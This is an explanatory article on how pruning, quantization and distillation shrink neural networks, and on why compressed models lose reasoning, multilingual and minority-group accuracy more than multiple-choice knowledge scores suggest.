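# Why compressed neural networks lose some abilities more than others, and what this means for deploying them

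## How are neural networks compressed, and how is the result judged?

Model compression makes a trained neural network smaller or reduces the computation it needs, while keeping its behaviour close to the original. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the network does well on a set of examples. The aim is generalisation, which means doing well on inputs that were not used in training. Compression starts from the dense model, which is the trained network with all its weights in place.

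Most current work concerns language models. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns the tokens of a text into lists of numbers and passes these through a stack of layers. Nearly all the weights are in parts of the layers where each output is a sum of the incoming numbers, each multiplied by its own weight. The incoming numbers, called the layer's activations, change with every text, while the weights stay the same. After the last layer, the model has a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and running the stack again.

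### Who compresses models, and why

Neural networks are usually compressed to save memory. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has 175 billion weights. At the customary 16 bits (two bytes) each, they take up 350 gigabytes, while a B200, one of NVIDIA's large data-centre chips, has 192 gigabytes of memory, as Lin, Tang and colleagues point out in *AWQ* (2023). Compression can also make a model faster, because a model writing for a single user has to read its weights again for every token. The KV260, a small circuit board discussed in *On-Device Qwen2.5* (2025), can move 19.2 gigabytes a second. It could read one gigabyte of weights about 19 times a second, which would limit a model of that size to about 19 tokens a second. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size would raise the limit to about 77.

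Companies that run models in data centres face the same constraint on a larger scale. In *Prune, Don't Merge*, Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026) compressed two models and tested them on tasks from the products of Hostinger, a web-hosting company, such as writing marketing emails and sorting goods into shop categories. One of the models, Qwen3-30B, is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers has 128 parallel sub-networks, called experts, and only eight run for each token. The model needs about as much computation as one with 3 billion weights, but it has to keep all 30 billion of its weights in memory, which takes 61.1 gigabytes.

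Another reason to compress a model is to run it on a phone, laptop or other small device. Lin and colleagues mention the benefits of privacy, use without a connection and no delay from a remote server. With 4-bit weights, they ran a 13-billion-weight model at 30 tokens a second on a laptop graphics chip with 8 gigabytes of memory. At 16 bits, the weights alone would have needed 26 gigabytes.

### Removing parts of the network

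Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero, and sparsity is the share of weights that are zero. For example, suppose an output adds two inputs with weights 0.2 and 0.5, and on typical text the first input is about 10 and the second about 1. The output is then about 0.2 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5. Removing the larger weight changes it to 2.0, while removing the smaller one changes it to 0.5, a much larger error.

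Magnitude pruning, the simplest method, makes this mistake because it deletes the weights closest to zero and ignores their inputs. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses a two-weight case of this kind to motivate Wanda, which ranks each weight by its size times the typical size of its input. SparseGPT (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) also adjusts the surviving weights to make up for the deleted ones. Both methods need calibration data, a small sample of text run through the dense model to measure the size of its activations. Sun and colleagues used 128 passages of web text.

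Ordinary chips multiply by zero no faster than by any other number, so scattered zeros do little to speed up a network. The 2:4 pattern is a compromise that suits the hardware by keeping two of every four neighbouring weights. *Compression Trinity* (Mozaffari, 2026) explains that recent NVIDIA chips store only those two weights and a short index of their positions, then skip the other multiplications, which doubles the theoretical peak speed. But the pattern restricts which weights can be kept, so if three important weights fall in the same group of four, one of them must be removed. On LLaMA-2-7B, a small Meta model, Sun and colleagues report a mean accuracy over seven tests of 59.7 percent for the dense model, 56.2 percent when Wanda removed half the weights without the 2:4 restriction, and 48.8 percent when half were removed in the 2:4 pattern.

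Pruning can also remove whole layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its result to its input and passes on the sum, so a layer that adds little is a candidate for removal. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) compared the input and output of each block of layers, deleted the block where the two were most alike, and connected the layers on either side. With a little retraining, they could remove about half the layers of Llama-2-70B before its scores on common question-answering tests collapsed.

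In a mixture-of-experts model, the natural unit to remove is the expert. A small component called the router selects the experts for each token. In *REAP the Experts*, Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025) deleted the experts that, when selected, contribute least to a layer's output. Removing half the experts from Qwen3-Coder-480B and Kimi-K2, two very large open models, lowered their scores on code-writing tests by no more than 2 percent. An alternative is to merge similar experts into one.

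### Storing or rebuilding the weights more cheaply

Quantization stores weights, and sometimes activations, with fewer bits per number. A number of N bits can take 2ᴺ values, so 4 bits allow sixteen and 3 bits allow eight. In the simplest scheme, which Lin and colleagues write out as a formula, a group of weights shares one step size: the largest weight in the group, ignoring its sign, divided by 2ᴺ⁻¹. Every weight then moves to the nearest multiple of the step. For a group whose largest weight is −0.80, the step is 0.1 at 4 bits and 0.2 at 3 bits:

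| Original weight | At 4 bits | At 3 bits |
|---|---|---|
| −0.80 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| 0.31 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 0.12 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

One unusually large weight thus coarsens the grid for all its neighbours, and the smallest weight vanishes just as it would under pruning.

Better methods distribute the rounding error so that it does less harm. GPTQ (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) rounds the weights column by column. After each step, it adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded to cancel part of the error. Before rounding, AWQ (Lin and colleagues) scales up the weights that multiply the largest activations and scales down those activations to match, so that rounding changes the important products less.

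Low-rank factorisation replaces a large table of weights with the product of two thin ones. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16.8 million entries, while two thin tables of 4,096 by 256 and 256 by 4,096 together have 2.1 million, one eighth as many. This works better the more repetitive the original table is, and Mozaffari considers it insufficient alone because it loses fine detail. A low-rank correction can also be added beside a compressed layer to restore part of what the layer lost.

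Distillation trains a smaller network, the student, to imitate the outputs of the larger one, the teacher. The student is often a heavily pruned copy of the teacher, as in *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), which applies pruning and distillation to a Polish-language model. A survey, *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (2026), reports that distillation produces compact models with good accuracy, but warns that training is costly and that students can fall short on complex reasoning.

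### One-shot compression and retraining

*Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* (2015) describes training a network, deleting its small weights, then retraining the rest. It calls retraining critical because accuracy drops significantly without it. Retraining a model with billions of weights takes a lot of computation, which is why one-shot methods became attractive. They compress the trained model once, using some calibration data, without retraining it. GPTQ took about four hours on one chip to compress models of roughly 175 billion weights, and SparseGPT took under four and a half.

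Without retraining, the choice of pruning method matters a good deal. Frantar and Alistarh tested one-shot pruning on OPT-175B, an open model comparable in size to GPT-3. With magnitude pruning, the model kept its accuracy only up to 10 percent sparsity, and accuracy collapsed completely beyond 30 percent, while SparseGPT reached 60 percent with minor loss. Quantization can also be done with or without training. Post-training quantization rounds a finished model, while quantization-aware training simulates the rounding during training so that the weights can adapt to it. A middle course is to train the model briefly after compressing it, which Gromov and colleagues call healing. In their experiments, this took little enough compute to run each one on a single chip.

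von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UNICOMP*, measured what several methods cost and save on LLaMA-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights. Minitron-Width in the table below is a distilled student with about half the teacher's weights, and its compression time is an estimate.

| Version | Tokens per second | Delay (ms) | Chip memory in use (GB) | Time to compress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model | 41,498 | 955 | 20.4 | – |
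| Wanda, half the weights, scattered | 42,337 | 938 | 20.4 | 41 seconds |
| Wanda, 2:4 pattern | 71,194 | 588 | 20.4 | 41 seconds |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 41,562 | 730 | 10.5 | 10 minutes |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 38,150 | 661 | 10.5 | 17 minutes |
| Minitron-Width | 68,595 | 664 | 13.7 | 120 hours |

Scattered pruning had almost no benefit in this set-up, even though half the weights were zero. The 2:4 pattern raised throughput, the total number of tokens per second, by about 70 percent but saved no memory. Quantization to 4 bits halved the memory and shortened the delay but did not raise throughput. The student improved on the dense model in memory, delay and throughput, but training it took an estimated five days on machines with 20,480 gigabytes of chip memory between them. Someone short of memory and someone short of speed would reasonably pick different methods, even before considering the quality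 of the answers.

### How the result is scored

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token of ordinary text, often text from Wikipedia. The calculation takes the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, averages the logarithms of those probabilities, reverses the sign and undoes the logarithm:

PPL = exp( −(1/T) · Σ log p(token t | the tokens before it) )

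where T is the number of tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one tenth would have a perplexity of 10, and lower is better. The dense version of OPT-6.7B scores 10.86. Lin and colleagues found that plain rounding to 3 bits pushed this up to 23.54, and that AWQ held it at 11.39.

Measuring how well a compressed model predicts ordinary text takes little compute and detects small changes, but it can miss a collapse in another ability. Gromov and colleagues deleted more and more layers from a model, fine-tuning it each time to repair the damage. Its prediction of ordinary text worsened slowly and smoothly. Its accuracy on MMLU, a large set of four-option exam-style questions, stayed almost flat and then dropped suddenly to the level of random guessing, with no matching jump in prediction error.

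Tests of ability come in two formats. In multiple-choice scoring, the tester supplies the possible answers and counts the model as correct if it gives the right one the highest probability. Lasby and colleagues stress that the model writes no tokens in such a test. In open generation, the model writes the answer itself, token by token, so an early wrong token can spoil the rest. Customers mostly use models for open generation, but research on compression has relied heavily on multiple-choice scoring and perplexity.

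To compare losses across tests of different difficulty, researchers divide the compressed model's score by the dense model's score on the same test. This ratio, usually given as a percentage, is called retention. Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, use it to compare groups of questions on which the dense model's scores differed. Retention can overstate how much ability a model has kept on multiple-choice tests, because random guessing earns marks. After 2:4 pruning with Wanda, LLaMA-3.1-8B kept 6 percent of its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that require a written answer, and 13 percent on the harder MATH-500. It kept 74 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four options, but its score fell from 33 percent to 25 percent, which is what guessing would yield. von Rad and colleagues average the three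 retention figures into a reasoning retention of 31 percent, most of which comes from GPQA-Diamond, where the pruned model did no better than chance.

Averages can also hide a loss when no score is near chance. Sun and colleagues report their main accuracy results as a mean over seven tests, and by that measure LLaMA-2-70B went from 67.08 to 67.03 percent when half its weights were removed. Such a small change in the mean could reflect seven small changes, or a large loss offset by gains elsewhere. In the Hostinger results, Qwen3-30B had an average retention of about 98 percent over the five tasks after a quarter of its experts were removed by the method of Lasby and colleagues. Its accuracy at copying brand names rose by 3.9 points and its scores on three other tasks barely changed, but the share of acceptable descriptions of web domains fell from 93.5 to 80.5 percent.

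Compression can affect languages even more unevenly. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) used Wanda to remove half the weights of Qwen3-8B, then had the model write free-form answers to questions in several languages. Accuracy fell by 1.1 points in English and 21.3 in Swahili, so a developer who tested only in English would have seen almost no damage.

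## Which abilities suffer most under compression?

Compression usually harms a model's ability to work through a mathematics problem in writing more than its scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests. But this ranking changes with the model, the compression method and the severity of the compression, and it partly reflects how the tests are scored.

### Losses by ability

von Rad and colleagues designed UNICOMP to compare abilities as well as speed and memory. They applied seven compression methods, mostly to two models of similar size, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, and used more than 40 datasets. Thirty of the datasets cover reliability, which includes safety and fairness, and the rest cover four groups of abilities.

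The knowledge score is the average retention on five multiple-choice tests: MMLU, two sets of school science questions (ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge), and two tests of everyday common sense (HellaSwag and PIQA). The reasoning score is the average for GSM8K, MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond. The instruction-following score comes from IFBench, 300 prompts that place constraints on the answer. The multilingual and cultural score is an odd mixture of equal parts translated MMLU and BBQ, a test of social bias.

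The table gives retention in percent. Minitron-Depth is a distilled student with half of its teacher's layers.

| Version | Knowledge | Multilingual and cultural | Instruction following | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, Wanda, half the weights | 84 | 68 | 73 | 40 |
| LLaMA, AWQ, 4 bits | 100 | 96 | 100 | 87 |
| LLaMA, GPTQ, 4 bits | 100 | 90 | 89 | 81 |
| LLaMA, Minitron-Depth | 92 | 66 | 49 | 47 |
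| Qwen, Wanda, half the weights | 90 | 93 | 84 | 79 |
| Qwen, AWQ, 4 bits | 99 | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| Qwen, GPTQ, 4 bits | 99 | 96 | 91 | 99 |

Pruning lowered scores on written mathematics the most. The pruned LLaMA model solved 19.5 percent of GSM8K problems, down from 76.8, and 7.6 percent of MATH-500, down from 30.2. It kept about a quarter of its original score on each, and the average share it kept across the reasoning benchmarks was 40 percent only because it kept more on GPQA-Diamond. The Qwen model lost far less from the same pruning and still solved 75.8 percent of GSM8K, down from 86.7. However, its score on the harder MATH-500 problems fell from 75.6 to 42.6, a larger loss than its reasoning average suggests.

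Quantization to 4 bits left both models' knowledge scores almost unchanged. LLaMA lost some reasoning ability, mainly on MATH-500, where its score fell from 30.2 percent to 22.0 with AWQ and 19.8 with GPTQ. Several of the tests are small, so these differences are somewhat uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for LLaMA's reasoning retention under GPTQ is 71 to 91 percent, so a real loss is likely. Qwen's interval under AWQ is 86 to 105 percent, which is compatible with no loss. The interval for the pruned LLaMA's instruction following is 52 to 94 percent, so the 73 in the table is only a rough estimate.

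The gap between knowledge and reasoning also appears with compression methods other than pruning. Minitron-Depth scored 60.9 percent on MMLU, close to its teacher's 61.4, but only 30.0 percent on GSM8K. Von Rad and colleagues suggest one possible reason: developers usually check new compression methods on tests like MMLU and ARC, so they may have ended up selecting methods that protect those scores.

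### Does knowledge really survive?

Because guessing inflates retention on multiple-choice tests, a fairer measure subtracts the guessing score from both results before dividing:

retention above chance = (compressed score − guessing score) / (dense score − guessing score)

The next table shows this correction for the LLaMA model with half its weights pruned by Wanda. Guessing scores 50 percent on PIQA's two-option questions, 25 percent on the other multiple-choice tests, and almost nothing on GSM8K and MATH-500.

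| Test | Dense score | Pruned score | Retention (%) | Retention above chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 80.7 | 76.0 | 94 | 85 |
| ARC-Easy | 77.7 | 68.2 | 88 | 82 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 68.2 | 86 | 80 |
| ARC-Challenge | 53.5 | 45.0 | 84 | 70 |
| MMLU | 61.4 | 40.6 | 66 | 43 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 33.3 | 23.3 | 70 | none |
| GSM8K | 76.8 | 19.5 | 25 | 25 |
| MATH-500 | 30.2 | 7.6 | 25 | 25 |

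Retention falls from a reported 66 percent to 43 on MMLU, and from a reported 70 percent to zero on GPQA-Diamond. The average over the five knowledge tests drops from 84 to 72 percent. That is still well above written mathematics, but much of the lead comes from the tests of common sense and easy science. MMLU, which depends more on specialised facts, is closer to the mathematics tests than to PIQA.

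In an earlier benchmark, *Compressing LLMs*, Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues (2023) found that factual knowledge was among the first abilities to decline. They tested Vicuna, a family of open chat models from that year, and counted a compressed model as matching the dense one if it lost no more than 5 percent of the dense model's score. On trivia questions answered from memory, pruned models matched the dense one up to 20 or 25 percent sparsity and then failed rapidly. Scores fell more gradually on MMLU, and Jaiswal and colleagues' explanation was that selecting an answer is easier than producing one. In open-ended conversation, pruned models also matched the dense one only up to about 25 percent sparsity, and their replies became more repetitive.

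The same models did much better when the prompt contained the information they needed. When given documents for each trivia question, the 7-billion-weight Vicuna matched its dense version up to about 40 percent sparsity, and the 13-billion-weight Vicuna did so up to about 50 percent. News summaries also held up well, although their quality fell faster for articles of 790 words or more.

Some older models could be pruned more heavily before they lost facts. Namburi, Sreedhar and colleagues (*The Cost of Compression*, 2023) applied magnitude pruning to BERT and similar models, then had them fill in the missing word in statements of fact and common sense. Accuracy barely changed at up to 30 percent sparsity but fell rapidly beyond 50 percent.

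UNICOMP and the Vicuna experiments seem to disagree partly because UNICOMP's knowledge tests supply the possible answers and the Vicuna trivia questions do not. Pruning damages a model's ability to write out facts, as it does with mathematics, before it damages the ability to pick the right answer from four options or find it in a supplied document. Neither study uses the same questions in both formats, so the results don't show whether a pruned model has lost a fact or can no longer retrieve it.

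### Mild and severe cuts

The first ability to decline under mild compression may not be the one that declines most under severe compression. *You Only Need 2/3 of the Chosen Experts* (Chen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) studied mixture-of-experts models, keeping every expert in memory but running only the router's top few choices for each token. This saves computation but not memory. Across nine models, running about two thirds of the usual number of experts preserved 98.8 percent of the original performance on average.

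The table shows Qwen3-30B's percentage retention as the number of experts used per token falls from the usual eight. The knowledge columns cover four multiple-choice tests, and the last column covers five tests in which the model writes out a solution or a program.

| Experts per token | Knowledge | Knowledge above chance | Mathematics and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 97 | 95 | 100 |
| 5 | 94 | 89 | 98 |
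| 4 | 90 | 79 | 92 |
| 3 | 80 | 61 | 74 |
| 2 | 60 | 21 | 13 |

By ordinary retention, knowledge is weaker than mathematics and code down to four experts, but stronger below that. At two experts, the model can hardly write out a solution to a problem but appears to keep 60 percent of its knowledge. Chen and colleagues attribute the collapse in problem-solving to the length of the answers, which gives errors more chances to build up. In eight of their nine models, mathematics and code were the least robust group under severe cuts.

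Guessing also inflates the knowledge scores here. At two experts, three of the four knowledge tests are at or near guessing level. After correcting for guessing, knowledge still trails mathematics and code at three experts, and the order reverses only at two. The reversal is clearer in MiniMax-M2.7, a larger model that also normally runs eight experts. With three, it kept 66 percent of its above-chance knowledge score and 44 percent of its score on mathematics and code. The number of experts at which the order reverses therefore varies a good deal between models.

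Within mathematics, accuracy also falls more on harder problems. With three experts, Qwen3-30B still solved 88.5 percent of GSM8K, down from 94.4. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong secondary-school students, its score fell from 74.1 to 40.0.

### Quantized models on harder tasks

Quantization also harms hard mathematics more than easy mathematics. In *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. With the best methods, 4-bit weights lowered scores by only about one point on average. At 3 bits with AWQ, a reasoning model with 7 billion weights fell from 91.4 to 89.0 percent on GSM8K, but from 45.0 to 30.0 percent on the much harder AIME problems. *Quantization Meets Reasoning* (2025) also reports larger losses on harder problems, and finds that small models suffer more than large ones.

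In *Exploring the Trade-Offs*, Lee, Park and colleagues disagree that hard tasks always lose most. The disagreement is partly about whether to measure loss in points or as a share of the original score. When GPTQ reduced Llama-3.2-1B to 4 bits, its GSM8K score fell by 25.3 points, while its score on a set of much harder mathematics problems fell by only 3.9. But the original model had scored just 4.2 percent on the hard set, so it had few points to lose. The compressed model kept 7 percent of the original score there and 24 percent on GSM8K.

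Other results in the same study do not follow task difficulty. AWQ at 4 bits cut Llama-3.1-405B's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 76.2 to 47.5, but its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell only from 60.0 to 58.6. GPTQ at 4 bits lowered the IFEval score by just 3.3 points, so neither the size of the model nor the number of bits can explain the large drop.

A quantized model may also take longer to reach the right answer. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) finds that low-bit models tend to write more tokens on problems that the original model can solve. Liu and colleagues saw longer answers only under aggressive quantization, particularly in smaller models. Longer answers offset some of the speed that compression was supposed to gain, and accuracy scores don't measure this slowdown.

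Long documents are another weak point. In *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025) tested five models on finding short pieces of information hidden in texts of up to 128,000 tokens, reasoning about whole novels, and writing biographies and stories. Averaged over all the tasks, 8-bit quantization lowered scores by less than one point, and 4-bit quantization lowered them by between 1.8 and 6.9 points, depending on the method. The losses in finding information grew with the length of the text. Vicuna's success with supplied documents therefore does not guarantee that a compressed model can search a very long one.

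The largest of these losses came from nf4, a 4-bit format that needs no calibration data and is the default in some widely used software. On a multilingual version of the search task, Llama-3.1-70B lost 59 points with nf4, while Qwen-2.5-72B, a model of almost the same size, gained 0.6. A developer who tested only the Qwen model would have had no reason to suspect the format.

There is much less evidence on tool use, such as calling a search engine or running a program. Von Rad and colleagues tested models on 241 user requests that call for a tool. LLaMA's score fell from 68.5 to 48.1 percent when Wanda removed half the weights, and to about 65 percent with either 4-bit method. Qwen's score fell only from 53.5 to 50.6 percent under the same pruning. But the requests are part of a robustness test, which checks how a model handles unfamiliar inputs, so the results are weak evidence about whether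 a compressed model can carry out a long series of tool calls.

### Languages with less training text

The evidence is mixed on whether compression most harms the languages with the least training text. Wen and colleagues measured a large loss in Swahili, but von Rad and colleagues reported no consistent extra loss in a lower-resource group (Bengali, Indonesian, Korean, Swahili and Yoruba) compared with ten widely used languages.

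Correcting for guessing changes that result for pruning. With half its weights removed by Wanda, LLaMA kept 75 percent of its score in the higher-resource group and 67 percent in the lower-resource one. When only the score above chance is counted, it kept 57 and 30 percent. The dense model was already closer to guessing in the lower-resource languages, so ordinary retention understated the damage more there. With 4-bit AWQ quantization, the lower-resource group did not lose more after the correction, keeping 98 percent compared with 93 percent for the higher-resource group.

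Mekala and colleagues also found larger losses outside English, though the languages with the least text did not always lose the most. In their search task, which covered 26 languages, nf4 lowered scores by an average of 14 points in well-resourced languages other than English and 8.4 points in low-resource ones. English scores fell by no more than 4.6 points with any 4-bit method. At 8 bits, scores in all three groups stayed close to the originals.

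The pattern of losses can differ between two models even when the format and the test are the same. In *The Multilingual Quantization Tax*, Soualhi (2026) applied nf4 to small versions of Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and gave them ten-option exam questions in eight languages. The larger Gemma model lost 11.4 points in Arabic, 3.9 in Hindi and 4.3 in English. The larger Qwen model lost 2.7 in Arabic, 7.0 in Swahili and nothing in English. Two models are too few to tell which features of their training cause the difference. Soualhi also switched off the models' written reasoning, which might have reduced the losses.

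Some of the starting scores in that study are too low to be useful. Before quantization, the larger Qwen model scored 3.6 percent in Hindi, well below the 10 percent expected from guessing. This suggests that the model was mostly failing to give a valid answer, so the further drop to 1.5 percent is weak evidence about its knowledge of Hindi or of the exam subjects.

### What is stable and what varies

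In most of the studies, quantization to 4 bits usually does less harm than removing half the weights, and 8 bits is safer still. Most also show that when compression is severe enough to do real damage, long written solutions to hard problems tend to fail before short answers to easy ones. But even 8-bit quantization can do serious harm. Lee and colleagues found that SmoothQuant, which rounds both weights and activations, reduced the MMLU-Pro score of Llama-3.1-405B from 60.0 to 18.2, although the model still solved 92.7 percent of GSM8K.

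Model size accounts for some of the variation, and larger models tend to lose less. When von Rad and colleagues used Wanda to remove half the weights from Qwen3 models, the 0.6-billion-weight version fell from 41.3 to 4.8 percent on GSM8K, the 8-billion-weight version from 88.0 to 63.0, and the 14-billion-weight version from 89.3 to 79.0. When Chen and colleagues ran three experts instead of eight, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights kept 77 percent of its score on a set of hard written tests, while one with 30 billion kept 62 percent. Large models can still fail, as Llama-3.1-70B did under nf4.

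The severity of a cut depends on how many experts the model normally runs per token. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, normally runs four, and Qwen3-30B runs eight. When both were reduced to two, GPT-OSS-20B kept 96 percent of its score on mathematics and code, while Qwen3-30B kept 13 percent.

Studies disagree even about which academic subjects suffer most. In Soualhi's averages, physics and chemistry lost about 7.5 points each, and law and psychology lost about 3.7. Jaiswal and colleagues found the opposite in Vicuna, where the humanities and social sciences lost more than science and mathematics. The older Vicuna models may have had less scientific ability to lose.

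A test's format can widen or narrow the measured gap between knowledge and reasoning, even for the same model. After being pruned with Wanda in the 2:4 pattern, LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 27.6 percent on MMLU. It kept 45 percent of its original score, but only 7 percent of its original margin over the 25 percent expected from guessing, which is about the same as the 6 percent it kept on GSM8K.

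## Why does removing weights hurt some inputs more than others?

A compressed network uses the same changed weights for every input, but the changes affect some answers more than others. Compression does more harm when the original answer relied heavily on the changed weights, or when it scored only slightly higher than the alternatives.

### One change, different costs

Training lowers a model's loss, a number that is small when the model gives the correct answer a high probability and large when it does not. Take any group of inputs, such as questions in Swahili or arithmetic problems, call it g, and write L_g for its average loss. If compression changes the weights by δ, the group's loss changes by roughly

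∇L_g · δ + ½ δᵀ H_g δ

The list δ records the change in each weight, so pruning a weight of 0.2 gives an entry of −0.2. The gradient ∇L_g lists the slopes, which are how fast the group's loss rises as each weight increases. The first term multiplies each slope by the matching entry of δ and adds up the results. The Hessian H_g is a table of curvatures with one entry for every pair of weights, showing how fast the slope for one weight changes as the other increases. The second term multiplies each entry by the changes in its two weights, adds up the products and halves the total. The formula leaves out further terms that matter more as the changes get larger, so it is more accurate for gentle rounding than for removing half the weights.

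The same δ applies to every group, but each group has its own gradient and Hessian. Training drives the slope of the average loss to about zero, but the slopes for separate groups can still differ as long as they cancel when weighted by group size. If one group makes up 90 percent of the training data and another 10 percent, the smaller group's slope must be nine times as steep as the larger group's, in the opposite direction. The table shows an invented example in which pruning removes a single weight of 0.2.

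| Group | Slope | Curvature | Slope term | Curvature term | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large (90% of data) | 0.1 | 1 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Small (10% of data) | −0.9 | 10 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.38 |

The average loss rises by only 0.038, all of it from the small group. If the weight had been −0.2 instead, removing it would have raised the large group's loss by 0.04 and the small group's by 0.02. A steep slope therefore makes a group sensitive to compression, but whether its loss rises or falls depends on which way the weight moves. Positive curvature raises the loss in either direction.

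The same formula can help decide which weights to remove. *FairCompressAgent* (2026) estimates each weight's curvature separately for a group that the model serves badly and one that it serves well. It then favours changes that should harm the badly served group little relative to the other.

### What pruned image classifiers got wrong

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 image classifiers at each level of sparsity and compared them with 30 dense ones. They called a test image a Pruning Identified Exemplar if the label that the pruned networks chose most often differed from the label that the dense networks chose most often. The definition doesn't depend on the correct label, so an exemplar may be an image that pruning helped the networks to get right.

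The largest test used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with about 50,000 test images. The last column of the table gives the number of classes whose accuracy changed significantly relative to overall accuracy.

| Version | Accuracy (%) | Exemplars | Classes affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 76.68 | – | – |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.46 | 1,819 | 68 |
| 50% removed | 75.87 | 2,193 | 170 |
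| 70% removed | 75.02 | 3,073 | 372 |
| 90% removed | 72.60 | 5,136 | 637 |
| Rounded to 16 bits | 76.65 | 2,019 | 58 |
| Rounded to 8 bits (fixed-point) | 76.46 | 2,093 | 119 |

Some of these exemplars are probably noise. Rounding to 16 bits hardly alters a network, yet it produced more exemplars than removing 30 percent of the weights did. About 50 of 1,000 classes would also count as affected by chance, because Hooker and colleagues used a 5 percent significance threshold. The effect of light pruning is therefore hard to separate from chance in these figures. At 90 percent sparsity the effect is far too large for chance to explain, and the classes that lost accuracy lost more on average than the classes that improved gained.

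Even the dense networks classified only 39.8 percent of a sample of the exemplars correctly. To find out why, Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to describe 1,230 images without telling them which were exemplars. The participants judged that 44 percent of the exemplars required a fine distinction, such as telling a rock crab from a fiddler crab, compared with 9 percent of the other images. They saw several objects in 59 percent of the exemplars and 40 percent of the others. They also judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20 percent of the exemplars and 9 percent of the others.

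Hooker and colleagues suggested that dense networks use most of their capacity on unusual cases. Mislabelled examples complicate this reading, because a network that stops reproducing a wrong label has lost nothing useful. They are also easy to confuse with rare examples. In *A Tale Of Two Long Tails*, D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues (2021) trained networks on small images, some deliberately rare and others deliberately mislabelled. With ordinary training, the networks gave both kinds similarly low probabilities. When the researchers added altered copies of the uncertain images during training, the networks learned the rare cases much better, while the mislabelled ones stayed difficult. A developer therefore cannot tell from low confidence alone whether a case is worth protecting.

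### Gradients, curvature and a remedy

The second-order formula entered this debate through Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*. They turned it into an upper limit on how much a group's loss can rise:

rise in loss ≤ ‖∇L_g‖ · ‖δ‖ + ½ λ(H_g) · ‖δ‖² + smaller terms

The double bars denote the overall size of a list of numbers, and λ(H_g) is the largest curvature in any direction. The formula gives an upper limit, so it shows which groups could lose a lot, but a group may lose much less than its limit.

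To test the idea, they trained a network to classify the ethnicity of faces in the UTKFace dataset, then removed the smallest weights. White faces made up about 42 percent of the images and the residual group, "Others", about 7 percent. The dense network was more accurate on White faces and had a smaller gradient for them. As pruning increased, accuracy on White faces held steady or rose, while accuracy on "Others" fell sharply. Group size and initial accuracy are confounded here, since the small group was also the one the network classified least accurately. *Disparate Impact on Group Accuracy of Linearization for Private Inference* (2024) applies the same kind of limit to networks whose non-linear steps have been replaced by simpler linear ones, and also reports larger gradients for under-represented groups.

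To reduce the uneven harm, Tran and colleagues retrain the network with a penalty that pushes every group's average loss towards the overall average. Equalising the gradients and curvatures directly would follow the theory more closely, but it takes over ten times as long. On larger networks and three image datasets, the faster method generally narrowed the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups.

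The results for a small network are less encouraging. With 90 percent of the weights removed, retraining after pruning cut the accuracy gap between age groups from 13.4 points to 5.0, but overall accuracy fell from 55.9 to 47.2 percent. With 70 percent removed, the remedy lowered accuracy by 3.2 points and slightly widened the gap. Even without the remedy, the gap was smaller with 90 percent of the weights removed than with 30 percent, which one would not expect from the limit alone. The method also requires group labels for the training data, which a developer may not have for the rare skills or unusual requests that matter to a language model's users.

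### Later confirmation and dispute

Later work on image models found that careful training can avoid much of the harm. Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023), in *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, trained networks to recognise 40 attributes in photographs of celebrities. They measured how far each network exaggerated links in the data, such as the one between neckties and men. This bias grew little until about 90 to 95 percent of the weights were gone, then rose more steeply. They credit their better results partly to longer training and partly to pruning the network as a whole rather than layer by layer, as Hooker and colleagues had done. They agree with Hooker and colleagues about which cases are vulnerable, finding that the images whose labels changed were mostly ones the dense network had classified with low confidence.

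More recent evidence comes from speech recognition. In *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026) studied a system that joins a speech model to a language model. They removed the top two of the speech model's 32 layers and retrained the small component that connects the two models. The share of words the system transcribed wrongly fell from 21.6 to 21.1 percent overall but rose from 27.2 to 28.1 percent for Black speakers. When they removed eight layers, the error rate was 51.0 percent for Black speakers and 26.5 percent for Asian speakers, a gap of 24.5 points compared with 13.5 before pruning.

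Both groups' error rates nearly doubled over those eight layers. The gap in percentage points still widened, which matters to users, but this does not show that pruning harmed one group disproportionately. Accent gaps did not clearly widen in three other sets of recordings, in English, Danish and Dutch.

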